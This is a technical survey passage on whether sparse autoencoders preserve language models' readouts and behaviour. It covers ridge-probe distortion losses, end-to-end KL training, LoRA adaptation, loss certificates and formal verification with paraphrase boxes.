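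The levelling off doesn't help very weak signals. Losing a direction of size 1 causes 100 times as much squared error as losing one of size 0.01, but about 2,550 times as much readout distortion. A ridge probe could hardly read the weaker direction even before compression, so losing it changes few predictions.

An SAE differs from this simplified problem because its thousands of features can span the whole activation space, and the limit is on how many it uses for each input. If an SAE trained to preserve readouts keeps different directions, the cause must be something the simplification leaves out, such as which features are active, how they overlap or how training proceeds.

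### Task weights that reverse the choice

A user who cares more about some targets can change how the directions are ranked. If the prior gives weight $\omega_i$ to targets along direction $i$, the loss from dropping that direction becomes $\omega_i q_i^2$, and the best reconstruction keeps the $r$ directions where this loss is largest.

In the language-and-tense model, tense takes priority over language once its weight is about 3.9 times as large. With weights of 4 and 1, the penalty for losing tense is $4\times0.25=1$, compared with 0.98 for losing language. A reconstruction with room for one direction should therefore keep tense, even though it then explains 1% of the variance instead of 99%.

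The simple ranking works only if the prior and the activations have the same perpendicular directions, which means $\Sigma_y$ and $XX^\top$ must commute. If they don't, the best reconstruction may mix directions, and we can't choose which to keep by ranking their scores.

A low average also protects individual targets. Under the isotropic prior, no target of length one can have a distortion above $D^2$. For other priors, the limit is

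$$d(y)\le D^2\;y^\top\Sigma_y^{\dagger}\,y,$$

where $\Sigma_y^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix where that is possible and is zero elsewhere. The limit is loose for targets that the prior treats as rare. It doesn't apply to targets that need any direction the prior leaves out.

### Where a task prior might come from

The isotropic prior is convenient because it needs no labels, but it is less neutral than it sounds. Most of the labellings it averages over are meaningless, because it gives each token a random label, and two French tokens are no more likely to share a label than any other two tokens.

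Placing the randomness in the task's weights instead of its labels gives a very different neutral prior. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026), which deals with building representations for unknown later tasks, assumes that the true task's weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The labels are those weights applied to the activations, plus noise. Without the noise, $\Sigma_y$ is proportional to $XX^\top$, and each direction has a task weight of $\sigma_i^2$. The penalties for losing language and tense become $100\times0.98=98$ and $1\times0.25=0.25$, a ratio of 392 to 1. The penalty no longer levels off as a direction gets stronger, and it favours the strong direction even more than squared error does. Anyone who claims to have no preference between tasks therefore needs to specify whether they mean labels or weights.

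Between these two lie priors that favour plausible labellings. Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *Task Priors*, argue that a handful of hand-picked benchmarks covers too little of what people will use a model for. They use one model's features to judge which examples are alike, then make similar examples more likely to share a class. The probability that two examples do so is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}},$$

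where $s$ is their similarity and $T$ is a temperature. At $T=1$, a pair with similarity 2 shares a class 88% of the time, and a pair with similarity −2 does so 12% of the time. Raising the temperature moves both towards 50%. On image models, Patel and Balestriero found that their formulas for the mean and variance of performance over all such tasks agreed with the accuracy of real linear probes on part of ImageNet.

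A prior of this kind favours the same directions as the features it is built from. If those features came from the same activations that the SAE compresses, the prior would tend to favour directions that are already strong, much as random weights do. Features from a different model, or labels that the user has chosen, would avoid at least some of this circularity.

### From comparing networks to training an SAE

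Researchers judged representations by the predictions they support before anyone applied the idea to SAEs. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance between the internal representations of two neural networks. For each target up to a given size, it fits the best ridge predictor to each representation and compares the predictions. The distance is the largest gap over all such targets.

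The GULP distance was tested on 37 image classifiers by assigning random labels to 5,000 images and fitting a ridge regression from each classifier's representation to those labels. Of the distances compared, GULP with the same ridge penalty best matched the differences between the regressions' predictions on other images.

The formula for computing the distance doesn't quite match the definition. The proof moves the maximum over targets inside an average over inputs, which in general gives only an upper bound on the worst case. For example, if a reconstruction of the 2 × 2 identity has diagonal entries of 1.5 and 0.5, the worst target of length one has a distortion of 0.09, but the formula, which adds up the squared entries of $\Delta$, gives 0.127.

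In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) give the interpretation that fits the formula. They show that when $\Sigma_y=I$, the squared GULP distance on a finite sample equals the average squared difference between the two probes' predictions. They use the same matrix $K_X$ as Deshpande.

Harvey and colleagues also show that other popular measures of similarity between networks compare the same kind of predictions, but with a different penalty on the probe. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) corresponds to penalizing only the size of the probe's weights, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to penalizing only the size of its predictions, and GULP to penalizing both. For cases where unrelated labels are unrealistic, they sketch a version in which similar inputs get similar labels, with a length scale that sets how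 similar the inputs must be. As the length scale shrinks to zero, this version reduces to the isotropic prior.

These papers compare existing representations, though Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggested using their distance in distillation, where a small network learns from a large one. Deshpande turns that distance into a loss for an SAE.

### Why a perfect readout score can still break the model

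Readout distortion can't serve as the only loss, because it ignores rotations. Another way of writing the prediction operator makes this visible:

$$K_X=I-n\lambda\,(XX^\top+n\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The prediction operator depends on the activations only through $XX^\top$, the matrix of their dot products. Applying the same rotation to every activation leaves these dot products unchanged, so the distortion is zero for every target. Conversely, if two sets of activations with the same number of dimensions have equal prediction operators, one is a rotation of the other, possibly with a reflection.

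If the SAE rotates everything by a quarter turn, the activation (2.0, −0.5) from the first example, which was clearly French and mildly future, becomes (0.5, 2.0). A refitted probe only has to rotate its weights in the same way, which leaves their length and the penalty unchanged. But the frozen neuron that switches on when the second number falls below −0.45 now receives 2.0, the original language value, so it responds to language instead of tense. The squared error is 8.5, twice the squared length of the original activation.

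A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can run on rotated activations if its weights are rotated to match. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for models that use RMSNorm, a simple form of normalisation, and use the result to compress models. They rotate what each block writes to the residual stream and undo the rotation where the next block reads it, so the outputs stay the same. Many older models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of the activation's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out one direction, so an arbitrary rotation doesn't pass through it unchanged. For these models, Ashkboos and colleagues first move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. Both the rotation and this extra step change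 the model's weights, so neither is possible in a frozen model.

### The training loss

Deshpande therefore keeps the squared error and adds readout distortion to it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\frac{\|X-\hat{X}\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}+\gamma\,\frac{\|(K_X-K_{\hat{X}})Y\|_F^2}{\max\{\|K_XY\|_F^2,\;\epsilon\}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The first term is the squared error divided by the total squared size of the activations. It penalizes reconstructions that depart from the coordinates the frozen model uses. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much the first two terms count.

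The second term estimates relative readout distortion from a sample of targets, the columns of $Y$:

1. Draw the targets from the task prior. For the isotropic prior these are random vectors and need no labels. For a structured prior, Deshpande adds targets from the family to be protected.
2. Fit ridge probes for these targets to the original activations and, separately, to the reconstructions.
3. Add up the squared differences between their predictions and divide by the squared size of the original predictions. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by almost zero.

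The ridge solution has an exact formula, so gradients can pass through the probe fitting step. Training therefore accounts for how a new probe would adapt to each change in the SAE.

The third term is the sparsity penalty, which TopK and BatchTopK SAEs don't need.

For the 2 × 2 identity with $\alpha=\gamma=1$ and no sparsity penalty, the loss treats three possible reconstructions as follows:

| Reconstruction | Relative squared error | Relative distortion, isotropic prior | Relative distortion, first target only | Loss, isotropic | Loss, first target only |
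|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first entry raised to 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.148 | 0.199 | 0.273 |
| B: second entry raised to 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.125 |
| Quarter turn | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The isotropic loss is the same for A and B, but a prior that contains only the first target gives B a lower loss. Without the squared-error term, the quarter turn would have the lowest loss under the isotropic prior.

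The ridge penalty must be chosen as carefully as the prior. If a group contains fewer activations than each activation has dimensions, a probe with almost no penalty can usually fit any labels, both before and after compression. Both prediction operators then approach the identity matrix, so their difference approaches zero however much the SAE has changed the activations. In the 2 × 2 example, lowering $n\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 cuts the distortion for the affected target from 0.037 to 0.00003. Raising it to 100 also makes the distortion tiny, because the probes' predictions are then close to zero.

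Deshpande sets the penalty so that $\operatorname{tr}(K_X)/n$ is 0.25, which gives the probe about one effective free parameter for every four examples. Readers need to know the penalty to interpret a readout-distortion score, just as they need to know the preprocessing to interpret variance explained.

### What the guarantees leave out

The results cover ridge regression, but many probes in interpretability research are logistic regression classifiers. In preliminary experiments, Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that when the task changed from linear to logistic prediction, GULP no longer predicted how representations would perform. An SAE with low readout distortion may still preserve logistic classifiers well, but this needs testing.

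The guarantees also hold only for the sampled activations and may fail on new text. For GULP, the error in estimating the distance from $n$ random inputs has a theoretical upper bound that scales as $1/(\lambda^3\sqrt{n})$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. If that bound were tight, making the penalty ten times smaller could require a million times as many inputs to keep the error the same.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, obtain a better result for a related distance that compares tables of dot products directly, as CKA does. They correct the obvious estimate, which is too high because it compares some inputs with themselves. The variance of the corrected estimate falls as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. Their proof doesn't cover the ridge version, which also requires estimating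 and inverting the covariance of the activations.

Nothing guarantees that the model's behaviour is preserved. The squared-error term penalises large rotations, but a small error can still push a frozen neuron across its threshold.

The theory also doesn't cover concept recovery. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity. If its code rotates and its decoder directions rotate to match, the reconstruction stays identical. A probe refitted on the whole code performs as well as before, but one limited to a few features may perform much worse.

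Suppose one entry of the code is 1 for French and −1 otherwise, and another is 1 for past tense and −1 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. Each entry identifies its concept perfectly. Rotating the two entries by 45 degrees makes one of the new entries the sum of the old two divided by $\sqrt{2}$. This new entry is zero for half of the inputs, and those inputs are equally likely to be French or not. The best guess from this entry alone about whether an input is French is therefore right 75% of the time, while a probe fitted to both entries is still always right.

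A real SAE can't rotate its code so freely, because most rotations would make the code dense or negative. Still, Gupte and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M after training it for five generations on text it had generated itself. They compared it with a copy trained for just as long on real text, and fine-tuned the original SAE for each model. Fine-tuning largely closed the gap between the two models in reconstruction and in the accuracy of probes on the full code, but probes limited to the top few features remained worse on the model trained on its own text. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect varied with the layer and the measure.

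## Reproducing the frozen model's behaviour

The later layers of a frozen model can't adapt to a reconstruction the way a refitted probe can. To preserve the model's behaviour, the reconstruction therefore has to keep the information in a form those layers can use with their existing weights.

"The same behaviour" can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence:

- The spliced model's outputs match the original's on average over ordinary text.
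- They match on each task the user cares about, including rare ones.
- The spliced model reaches its outputs by the same intermediate computation, so the activations at later layers match too.
- The outputs match on every input in a region, such as all paraphrases of a sentence.

These don't form a simple ladder. Outputs could match on every input, for example, while the later layers compute them in a different way.

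### What an average hides

Suppose splicing changes nothing except on one token in 100,000, where the output KL is 5 nats. If the original model was certain of that token, the spliced model gives it a probability of only 0.7%. Yet this adds only 5/100,000 = 0.00005 nats to the mean KL. Braun and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on 500 samples of web text, or about half a million tokens, which would contain around five such cases. If the model decides whether to refuse a request at those tokens, the mean is almost useless for measuring the behaviour that matters most.

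Averages are still the usual evidence. *Mind the Tail* (2026), which uses SAE features to select data, reports the mean output KL and the drop in top-1 accuracy, which is how often the model's most likely token is correct. The drop in accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions. If splicing in the SAE makes 100 correct predictions wrong and 100 wrong predictions correct, accuracy stays the same.

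Accuracy on a particular task can also fall while the average improves. Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs had slightly lower output KL on ordinary text than conventional SAEs, but the spliced model was 0.88–2.39 percentage points less accurate at completing sentences with the right name. A user interested in a particular behaviour has to test it directly, on enough text that contains it.

### Training on the outputs

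Conventional SAE training doesn't involve the model's outputs. In 2024, Braun and colleagues proposed end-to-end training, which does:

1. Run the frozen model on a text and record its output probabilities.
2. Splice in the SAE's reconstruction at one layer and run the remaining layers on it.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the two sets of outputs, and adjust the SAE's weights to reduce it. The model's weights stay fixed.

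The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \phi\,\|z\|_1,$$

where $z$ is the SAE's code and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. It has no squared-error term, so the SAE can drop anything that doesn't affect the outputs.

Braun and colleagues saw a risk in this. The reconstruction might produce the right outputs by an unusual route, for example by exploiting some transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. Their second loss therefore also penalises differences at the later layers:

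$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\|_2^2.$$

Here $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ and $a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ with and without splicing. The weight $\beta$ controls how much the later layers count. The loss still does not penalize the error at the SAE's own layer.

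They trained all three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, each starting with 46,080 features, and picked three at layer 6 that worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training loss | L0 | Features in use | Increase in next-token loss | Length of reconstruction relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| Output KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
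| Output KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

(The lengths leave out the first token of each text.)

In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the SAE trained on output KL alone needed 40% as many active features as the conventional SAE for the same increase in next-token loss. At equal L0, between 50 and 300, SAEs trained with either end-to-end loss increased next-token loss by less than 45% as much as conventional SAEs did. Giving the conventional SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not close the gap. However, end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as conventional training.

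### The same outputs by a different route

The SAE trained only on output KL matched the outputs about as well as the conventional SAE, but it left the activations at every later layer much further from the originals. Part of the reason is that its reconstructions were less than a third as long as the original activations (last column of the table). GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each layer, so a shortened activation at first gives the next layer much the same input as the original.

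The difference appears once later layers add their outputs. Suppose the activation is (3, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 1), for a total of (3, 1). If the SAE shrinks the activation to (0.9, 0), normalisation undoes the shrinkage in the next layer's input, so that layer still adds (0, 1). But the total is now (0.9, 1), which points in a very different direction. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs looked much better but still trailed the conventional one, so shrinkage explains only part of the gap.

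Penalising differences at later layers brought the activations about as close to the originals, by the last few layers, as the conventional SAE did. At layer 6, the first token's activation is much longer than the others, and the SAE trained only on outputs shrank it to 11% of its length. The SAE also trained to match later layers kept it at 99%, probably because such a large error would have dominated the squared differences at those layers.

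The choice of loss also affected whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learned similar features. Two conventional SAEs did, as did two trained with the later-layer penalty, but the features were quite different when SAEs were trained with output KL alone. Evidently, many sets of features can produce the same outputs, so reproducing the model's outputs is, alone, weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

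An SAE trained with the later-layer penalty can still discard information that a conventional SAE keeps. Braun and colleagues examined the direction along which layer-10 activations vary most. The SAE with the later-layer penalty reproduced an activation's position along this direction almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly at other tokens (0.262). They judged that the direction has little effect on the model's predictions at those tokens, so the loss is harmless for behaviour preservation. It could matter a lot for readout preservation, since a variable stored only along that direction would be hard to recover.

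Braun and colleagues also checked whether end-to-end training made features harder to understand. For about 200 features from each SAE, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation based on the five inputs that activated the feature most. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the feature's activity on other examples. SAEs with the later-layer penalty scored the same as conventional ones with similar L0. They scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6 than conventional SAEs that degraded the model's predictions by a similar amount, with no clear difference at layer 10.

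These scores show that the features can be described, but they don't establish concept recovery, because a feature can have an accurate description without reliably detecting any concept for which the user has labels. Later tests with labelled concepts were less favourable.

### A short fine-tune instead

End-to-end training is expensive because every step runs the language model with and without the SAE. It also rules out shuffling activations from different texts, which improves conventional training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, showed that most of the benefit is available at the end. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then used both squared error and output KL for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The loss for this last stage is

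$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}},$$

with $\alpha$ computed afresh for each batch. If the squared error is 200 and the output KL is 0.4, for example, $\alpha$ is 500. Both terms then contribute equally, and the total is still 200, so the sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight. Unlike either of Braun and colleagues' losses, this one penalises squared error at the SAE's own layer.

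Splicing a sparse autoencoder into the model increases next-token loss, and fine-tuning on squared error plus output KL reduced that increase by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40, 80 or 160 active features, fine-tuning did as well as or better than using both terms throughout training, and took about half the time. With only 20 active features it did worse and hadn't finished converging. Fine-tuning on output KL alone gave almost the same next-token loss but a much worse reconstruction.

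Much of the damage that conventional SAEs do seems to have a simple cause. Karvonen got over half of the improvement from just a rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, and about 60% from adding a small correction after the SAE. Adding such a correction to an already fine-tuned SAE barely helped, which suggests that the methods fix the same error.

The effect on concepts was mixed. Karvonen fine-tuned existing Gemma-2-2B SAEs for 15 million tokens and ran them through SAEBench. Three of its tests involve changing or switching off features:

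- RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, while leaving related facts alone.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off a concept's features disrupts the probe for that concept.

| Test | ReLU SAEs after fine-tuning | TopK SAEs after fine-tuning | Output KL and squared error throughout training |
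|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Better | Worse | Worse |
| SCR | Worse | Better | Worse |
| TPP | Worse | Better | Worse |

The first two columns compare each SAE with itself before fine-tuning, and the last compares SAEs with similar next-token loss. Changes were generally smaller and less consistent for TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs also improved substantially on sparse probing, where a single feature must predict a labelled concept. TopK SAEs got worse at unlearning, or removing chosen knowledge from the model by suppressing features. SAEs trained on both terms throughout also did worse on feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one.

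ReLU SAEs may have gained more on some tests because their reconstructions are less accurate to begin with and the L1 penalty makes their features systematically too weak. Karvonen suspects that full end-to-end training gave poor results because of the lack of shuffling, since neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations. But when he fine-tuned with 32 texts per batch instead of 2, which should reduce the problem, the scores hardly changed. He also raises the possibility that these SAEs represent the model's internal computation more accurately, and that this computation is too untidy to score well on the tests. The experiment cannot confirm this, but it does show that two SAEs can preserve next-token loss equally well and still differ considerably in how useful their features are.

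### Adapting the model to the SAE

Another way to make the outputs match is to leave the SAE alone and change the model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps each weight matrix $W$ and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, so they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. Chen and colleagues inserted a fixed SAE into the model and trained only $B$ and $A$, which brought the adapted model's outputs with the SAE closer to the original model's outputs without it.

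This reduced the increase in next-token loss by 30–55%. Larger corrections worked better, and training on 15 million tokens wasn't enough for them to converge. The improvement was greatest for larger models, smaller dictionaries and SAEs with fewer active features, perhaps because the initial damage was greater in those cases.

In most of these experiments, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, so the SAE receives the same activations and returns the same reconstructions. Probes refitted on those reconstructions, and sparse probes on the code, must therefore perform exactly as they did before the adaptation. Any improvement in behaviour comes entirely from the later layers' new weights.

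In the made-up model from the first section, for example, LoRA could move the frozen neuron's threshold from −0.45 to −0.35. The neuron would then respond correctly to the ReLU reconstruction, but it would also switch on for an original activation whose second number is −0.4, which the old neuron would not.

An explanation of the adapted model therefore describes a model similar to the original, not the original itself. That may be acceptable to someone who plans to deploy the adapted model with the SAE in place, but it's poorly suited to investigating why the original model did something, because the explanation may depend on weights the original never had. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model they interpret is no longer frozen.

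Karvonen's comparison gives a practical reason to change the SAE rather than the model. On Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the SAE worked much better than adapting only the model's later layers, and slightly better than adapting all of them. Also, if the SAE doesn't have a fixed number of active features, training the earlier layers can change the model's activations so that more features become active, which improves reconstruction but reduces sparsity.

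### A certificate, term by term

All these results are measurements on a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ask whether such measurements can support a guarantee about new text from the same source. Their certificate is an upper limit on the original model's average loss, calculated using the SAE.

They first mix the model's predictions in equal parts with a uniform distribution over all tokens. This keeps every token's probability above zero, which limits the loss to a range of width $C$, about 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. They then run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of calibration text, keeping the 64 strongest features for each token, and pool every feature that appears. Splicing in the SAE with only these pooled features gives a stand-in for the model, which they test on $N$ new sequences of 32 tokens.

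With probability at least $1-\theta$, the original model's average loss on new text is at most

$$\hat{R}_{\text{stand-in}} + \hat{g} + C\hat{m} + 2C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\theta)}{2N}} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\theta)}{2N}}.$$

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal set $\theta$ to 0.05. For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 sequences, the terms are as follows.

| Term | What it covers | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|
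| $\hat{R}_{\text{stand-in}}$ | Average loss of the stand-in | 6.206 |
| $\hat{g}$ | Average absolute difference in loss between the original and spliced models, per sequence | 0.915 |
| $C\hat{m}$ | Share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool (0.29%), each charged at the full range | 0.049 |
| Square-root terms | Allowance for testing a finite sample | 0.748 |
| Total | | 7.92 |

The certificate includes the loss added by the SAE twice. The original model's loss on this text is 5.29 bits. The stand-in's loss of 6.21 bits already includes the 0.92 bits that the SAE adds, and the certificate's second term adds those 0.92 bits again. With unlimited test data, the certificate therefore approaches the original model's loss plus twice the loss added by the SAE, plus a little for missing features.

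Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. With 10,000 sequences, the certificates for the SAEs they chose on three models were all well below that loss. For GPT-2 small, the certificate was 8.28 bits, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing and 7.19 for the model's own loss. The corresponding figures were 7.72, 17.97 and 5.94 for Gemma-2B, and 7.92, 16.97 and 5.30 for Llama-3-8B. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the SAEs came from different makers and sat at different depths.

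The choice of layer mattered a lot in Llama-3-8B. In the next table, the certificate's limit is its value with unlimited test data. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage from four options, and in WinoGrande it chooses which of two things a sentence refers to.

| Layer | Certificate's limit (bits) | Output KL (bits) | Same likeliest token | HellaSwag accuracy | WinoGrande accuracy |
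|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | | 63.4% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 26.29 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 27.3% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 25.24 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 25.2% | 50.9% |
| 12 | 19.32 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 30.6% | 52.6% |
| 16 | 17.05 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 40.3% | 56.1% |
| 20 | 12.52 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 44.1% | 56.0% |
| 24 | 10.72 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 54.1% | 64.6% |
| 28 | 10.55 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 56.2% | 59.2% |
| 30 | 7.17 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 58.2% | 61.9% |

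At layers 4 to 16, the limit is above 16.97 bits, so no amount of test data could make the certificate informative. At layer 16, the limit exceeds 16.97 bits only because of the missing features; without them it would be 16.17. A stricter version of the certificate, which must hold for every pool of the same size, needed about 450,000 sequences at layer 20 and about 5,000 at layer 30.

Errors at early layers have more layers left to grow, but this only partly explains the pattern. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also compared the models after only a few more layers. The late SAEs were already closer to the original at that point, and their errors barely grew afterwards, whereas errors from layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers. The certificate hardly varied with depth in GPT-2 small, so the pattern doesn't hold for all language models.

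Some of the damage also comes from how the SAEs were tested. The Llama SAEs were built to use 192 active features, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed 64 so that all three models had the same number. At layer 30, raising the number to 128 cut the test data needed for the stricter certificate from about 5,000 sequences to 1,000, while lowering it to 16 raised the amount needed to about 774,000. The early layers might do less badly if the SAEs were used as designed.

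### Why a limit on loss is weaker than equal behaviour

Layer 20 passes the test for a non-vacuous certificate, but the spliced model's most likely next token matches the original's only 36% of the time, and its HellaSwag accuracy is 19 points lower. The test is lenient because a language model is so much better than uniform guessing that it can lose most of its ability and still pass.

A tighter limit would help, but loss would still be the wrong quantity for comparing behaviour, because it can stay the same while output KL rises. The certificate also compares average losses over whole 32-token sequences, so if the spliced model does worse on one token and better on another by the same amount, the two differences cancel out.

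The averages also do not reliably rank layers for a particular task. Output KL is much lower at layer 30 than at layer 24, but WinoGrande accuracy is higher at layer 24.

Bounding the original model's loss doesn't require the SAE, since testing the model directly on the same 10,000 sequences gives an upper bound of 5.50 bits. The certificate is more useful as a diagnosis, because its terms separate the effects of reconstruction error, features missing from the pool and limited test data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal claim faithfulness only in average loss, and don't extend the claim to the meaning or causal role of features.

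The guarantee also applies only to text like the test text. The certificates remained non-vacuous when 15% of the tokens were replaced at random, but not on sequences of entirely random tokens. Even on ordinary text, the guarantee limits only the average error, so the error on any single input can still be large.

### Guarantees for every input in a region

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to rule out such failures with formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every point in a set instead of testing examples. They call an SAE δ-equivalent to the model on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activations if

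$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } \mathcal{H}.$$

The left-hand side is the largest error in any entry of the activation. An SAE is faithful in their sense if δ is small enough.

To build the set, they take a sentence, choose a word with many meanings, and generate paraphrases by changing the words before it. They record the activation at the chosen word for each paraphrase. The set is the smallest box that contains all these activations, so each coordinate ranges from its lowest to its highest recorded value. The box also contains many combinations of values that no paraphrase produces.

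Finding the smallest valid δ exactly is impractical, so Ladner and Althoff compute a lower and an upper limit for it. For the lower limit, an attack searches the box for the activation that the SAE reconstructs worst, and δ must be at least as large as the error it finds. For the upper limit, a verifier passes the entire box through the SAE at once. Wherever the SAE's activation function bends, the verifier replaces it with a straight line plus a margin wide enough to cover the difference. The resulting upper limit is always valid, but it can be much too high.

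For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the verified δ was typically below 1, about as much as the activations themselves differ between paraphrases. It rose steeply at later layers. The error found by the attack also rose, so the verifier's wide margins can't fully explain the increase.

This is compatible with the Llama-3-8B results, where late layers were the easiest to certify, because an SAE can have a larger δ at a late layer and still do less damage to the predictions. One reason is that δ measures error in the activation's own units, and the residual stream is a running total that tends to grow with depth. A late error also passes through fewer layers before it reaches the output.

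A small δ doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. The ReLU version of the made-up SAE moves each number towards zero by at most 0.1, so it is 0.1-equivalent on every possible activation, but the frozen neuron still gives the wrong answer whenever the second number lies between −0.55 and −0.45.

A guarantee about the outputs would require tracking the box through all the remaining layers. Ladner and Althoff propose doing this one block at a time, checking that every activation one block can produce falls within the box already verified for the next. They can't yet link all the blocks this way; at layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the box they can handle is about five times too small. For now, the guarantee covers only the reconstruction at a single layer.

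### Features under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff also tested whether an SAE's strongest features stay the same when the wording changes. They compared the top 20 features for the original sentence with the top 20 at the worst point the attack could find in the box. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. An index of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0.33 means they share half their features.

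Minor paraphrases replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. Medium paraphrases replaced every content word before the chosen word. For major paraphrases, a language model rewrote the sentence. The table gives the average over layers.

| Model | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
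| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.37 corresponds to about 11 shared features out of 20, 0.78 to between 17 and 18, and 0.13 to fewer than five. The SAEs for GPT-2 and the Qwen model were much less stable than the others.

These figures describe the worst activation found in the box, which may not correspond to any real sentence. The same is true of the paper's most striking example, a request about how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Ladner and Althoff allowed changes such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and at the worst point in the resulting box, all four biological features had dropped out of the top eight for "culture". But they found this point by searching for one that suppressed those features, so the example doesn't show that typing "somebody" would have had that effect.

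### Training an SAE for the worst case

An SAE trained only on clean examples has no particular reason to behave well in the rest of the box. Ladner and Althoff therefore fine-tuned OpenAI's SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that also depends on what happens there:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second measures the size of the set of possible SAE errors across the box, as calculated by the verifier. They set $\tau$ to 0.1, but raising it to 0.5 or 0.9 changed the median verified δ little.

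This verification-aware training lowered the verified δ by about 90%. It also made the SAE sparser, even though the loss has no sparsity penalty. The average number of active features on clean sentences fell from 74.4 to 13.9, and the number that could become active somewhere in the box fell from about 8,400 to 5,600. Ladner and Althoff treat the sparser code as more interpretable, but they didn't test whether its features capture labelled concepts better.

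The improvement also leaves a large error. The median verified δ was still about 50, while the boxes typically extended only 0.69 in each direction from their centres. Ladner and Althoff describe the loss in clean reconstruction as slight, but in a separate test with boxes extending only 0.01 in each direction, the median verified δ rose from 11.0 to 30.4 after such training. With boxes of 0.1, it fell from 320 to 95. Someone who mostly analyses ordinary text might reasonably prefer the original SAE.

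Training barely improved feature stability. Afterwards, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. This is a lower limit, so more may stay.

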